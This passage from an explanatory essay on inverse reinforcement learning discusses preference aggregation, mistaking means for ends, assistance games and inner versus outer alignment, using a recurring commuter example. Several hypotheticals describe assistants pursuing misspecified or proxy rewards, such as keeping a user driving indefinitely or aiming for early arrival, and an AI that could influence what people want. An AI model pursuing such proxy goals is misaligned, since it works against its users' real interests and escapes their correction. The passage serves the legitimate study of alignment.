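As an alternative, they propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role. A good assistant would acknowledge its uncertainty and leave hard choices to the person, and it might refuse to help harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than what they want for themselves. The proposal makes the target clearer, but people still have to agree on the standards, and the system has to learn from human judgements what counts as helpful.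 The system therefore still has to infer some things from behaviour, although from different behaviour than IRL usually studies.

### One driver or a whole city

Suppose a shortcut past a school saves 1,000 drivers two minutes each and exposes 100 families to more traffic. A planner that learns from the drivers' route choices will recommend the shortcut. The families may object strongly, but nobody's choice of route reflects their objections.

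Adding data about the families' choices would not be enough, because the planner would need a way to combine everyone's rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that all the people and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

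$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Behaviour does not determine the weights $w_i$ used to combine different people's rewards, and IRL doesn't provide a common unit for those rewards. Under a softmax model, a driver who picks the ring road 80% of the time might care a lot about the choice and choose erratically, or care less and choose carefully. An analyst who wants to add this driver's reward to someone else's has to decide how to compare the two people.

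Developers who pool the data still make this decision, but less visibly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that learning one reward from many people's comparisons amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of residents rank driving first, the bus second and cycling third, and 40% rank the bus first, cycling second and driving last. Driving wins 60% of comparisons with each alternative. The bus wins 40% of comparisons with driving and all those with cycling, an average of 70%, so the Borda count ranks it first. A majority vote would choose driving. The residents' preferences don't determine which rule is fairer.

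### When a means looks like an end

People care about far more than they ever have occasion to show. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never demonstrated this, yet anyone can predict it from their wish to stay healthy. He argues that an AI should infer values from other values in the same way, using the formula

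$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much a person values an outcome $o$ for its own sake. The impact terms measure how much $o$ changes the expected value of other outcomes $x_i$, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose the commuter dislikes driving, with $r=-5$, but values arriving on time at 100 and arriving late at 0. Driving gives a 90% chance of arriving on time and the train gives 60%. The impact of driving is 100 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 30, and its total value is 25. If the employer lets the commuter work from home, driving no longer affects punctuality and its value falls to −5. An assistant that has recorded only the total value of 25 would keep arranging drives.

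de Font-Reaulx claims that IRL encourages this mistake by treating what people value overall as if it were their reward. That is not entirely fair, since the Bellman equation keeps the two apart, although the shaping ambiguity often prevents an observer from doing so. His proposal would help an AI predict attitudes that follow from widely shared needs. It offers less help when basic values conflict, and he leaves open whether an AI should serve a desire that rests on a false belief.

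*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm a small error of this kind can do. Its example has three states, which could represent being at home, driving to a holiday, and being on holiday. Suppose that on average a commuter spends 98 days at home, with a reward of 0, then one day driving, with a reward of −1, and one day on holiday, with a reward of 200. The average reward is 1.99 a day. Now suppose an assistant's learned reward for driving is 3 instead of −1. By the learned reward, the same routine would average 2.03 a day, while driving forever would average 3. The assistant therefore keeps the commuter driving, at a true reward of −1 a day.

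Potential-based shaping would not cause this failure, because the rewards it adds cancel out, whereas the mistaken reward is given again for every day spent on the road. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning from comparisons can produce such a reward when people judge each step partly by where it leads. They chose an environment especially sensitive to this error, where the valuable state is hard to revisit and the means of reaching it is easy to prolong. A planner whose trips end at a chosen destination is fairly safe from the error, but an assistant whose task has no fixed end is more exposed.

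### The case for inverse reinforcement learning

An assistant has to infer something from what people do, whatever target its designers choose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that users often understand their objective only implicitly, so they cannot simply write it down. Even an assistant that follows the norms of its role needs to know whether today's meeting matters to the commuter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, and treat this as separate from learning how to help. Designers who reject preferences as the final target therefore still need methods for inferring them.

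People's mistakes may also be possible to model. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that people can infer someone's goal even from actions that fail. Their program does something similar by assuming that a person plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. For example, a driver who turns into a dead end on the way to the station still reveals the destination. The 2024 paper on preferences extends the idea, suggesting that many biases come from sensible use of limited time and attention. If so, an observer could rule out many implausible accounts of human error, including that people deliberately choose the worst option. Behaviour alone couldn't confirm the assumption, but psychological experiments could provide separate evidence for it.

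Partial knowledge of a reward can also be enough to act on. Suppose the assistant has to arrange tomorrow's trip and gives a 70% probability to the commuter caring mainly about time, and 30% to their wanting to avoid driving:

| Plan | Value if time matters most | Value if avoiding driving matters most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the car | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Buy a fixed train ticket | −10 | 10 | −4 |
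| Buy a flexible ticket and decide in the morning | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The flexible ticket is best unless the assistant is more than 90% sure that time matters most. An assistant that used only the most probable reward would commit to the car. Assistance games apply the same reasoning to asking questions and accepting correction. The benefit depends on the assistant considering a reward close to the true one and not becoming confident for bad reasons.

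Narrow value learning may also extend to broader goals. The Arbital essay points out that people have practical goals such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding their own wishes better. An AI that learned these goals reliably could pursue them skilfully while leaving the hardest questions to people. It could also help people deliberate by correcting errors they would recognise themselves. For example, it could help a city's residents work through whether to ban cars without having to decide the question itself. Its designers would still need a definition of "control" that was reliable even when the AI could influence what people want.

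The theory of IRL is useful even to researchers who never use demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues observe that researchers typically don't know when they can rely on a reward learning algorithm. Results on identifiability and misspecification help them find out, for rewards learned from comparisons as well as from behaviour. For an alignment researcher, a proof that some data cannot determine what people want may be as valuable as a new algorithm, because it shows where the system needs other evidence or human control.

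### From the right reward to a system that pursues it

Suppose IRL did recover exactly what the commuter values, and engineers trained an assistant on this reward. If arriving early always benefited the commuter during training, an assistant that aimed for early arrival would earn as much reward as one that aimed for the commuter's benefit. The difference would appear only later, perhaps when the commuter is ill and should stay at home. The engineers therefore face the same problem as the observer, because the assistant's behaviour in training fits more than one goal.

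*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several reasons why a model might do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere, including a misspecified reward, a change in the inputs, an adversarial prompt, and a failure of human oversight. Better inference of rewards directly addresses misspecification, but it addresses the other problems only partly, if at all.

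CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises an essay by Alex Turner that criticises a common three-step strategy: capture what people want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. IRL could help with the first step. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, an exact account of human values may not be the best training objective.

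Other researchers also treat inferring preferences as one task among several. Taylor et al. (2016) divided their research agenda between specifying values and making systems tolerate errors in the specification. In a talk on the state of the field, Christiano listed inferring preferences alongside verifying the properties of advanced systems. A developer could also try using IRL for verification, by inferring a reward from the assistant's own behaviour. But an assistant that aims for early arrival and one that aims for the commuter's benefit would behave the same until the developer tested them on a day when the commuter should stay at home.
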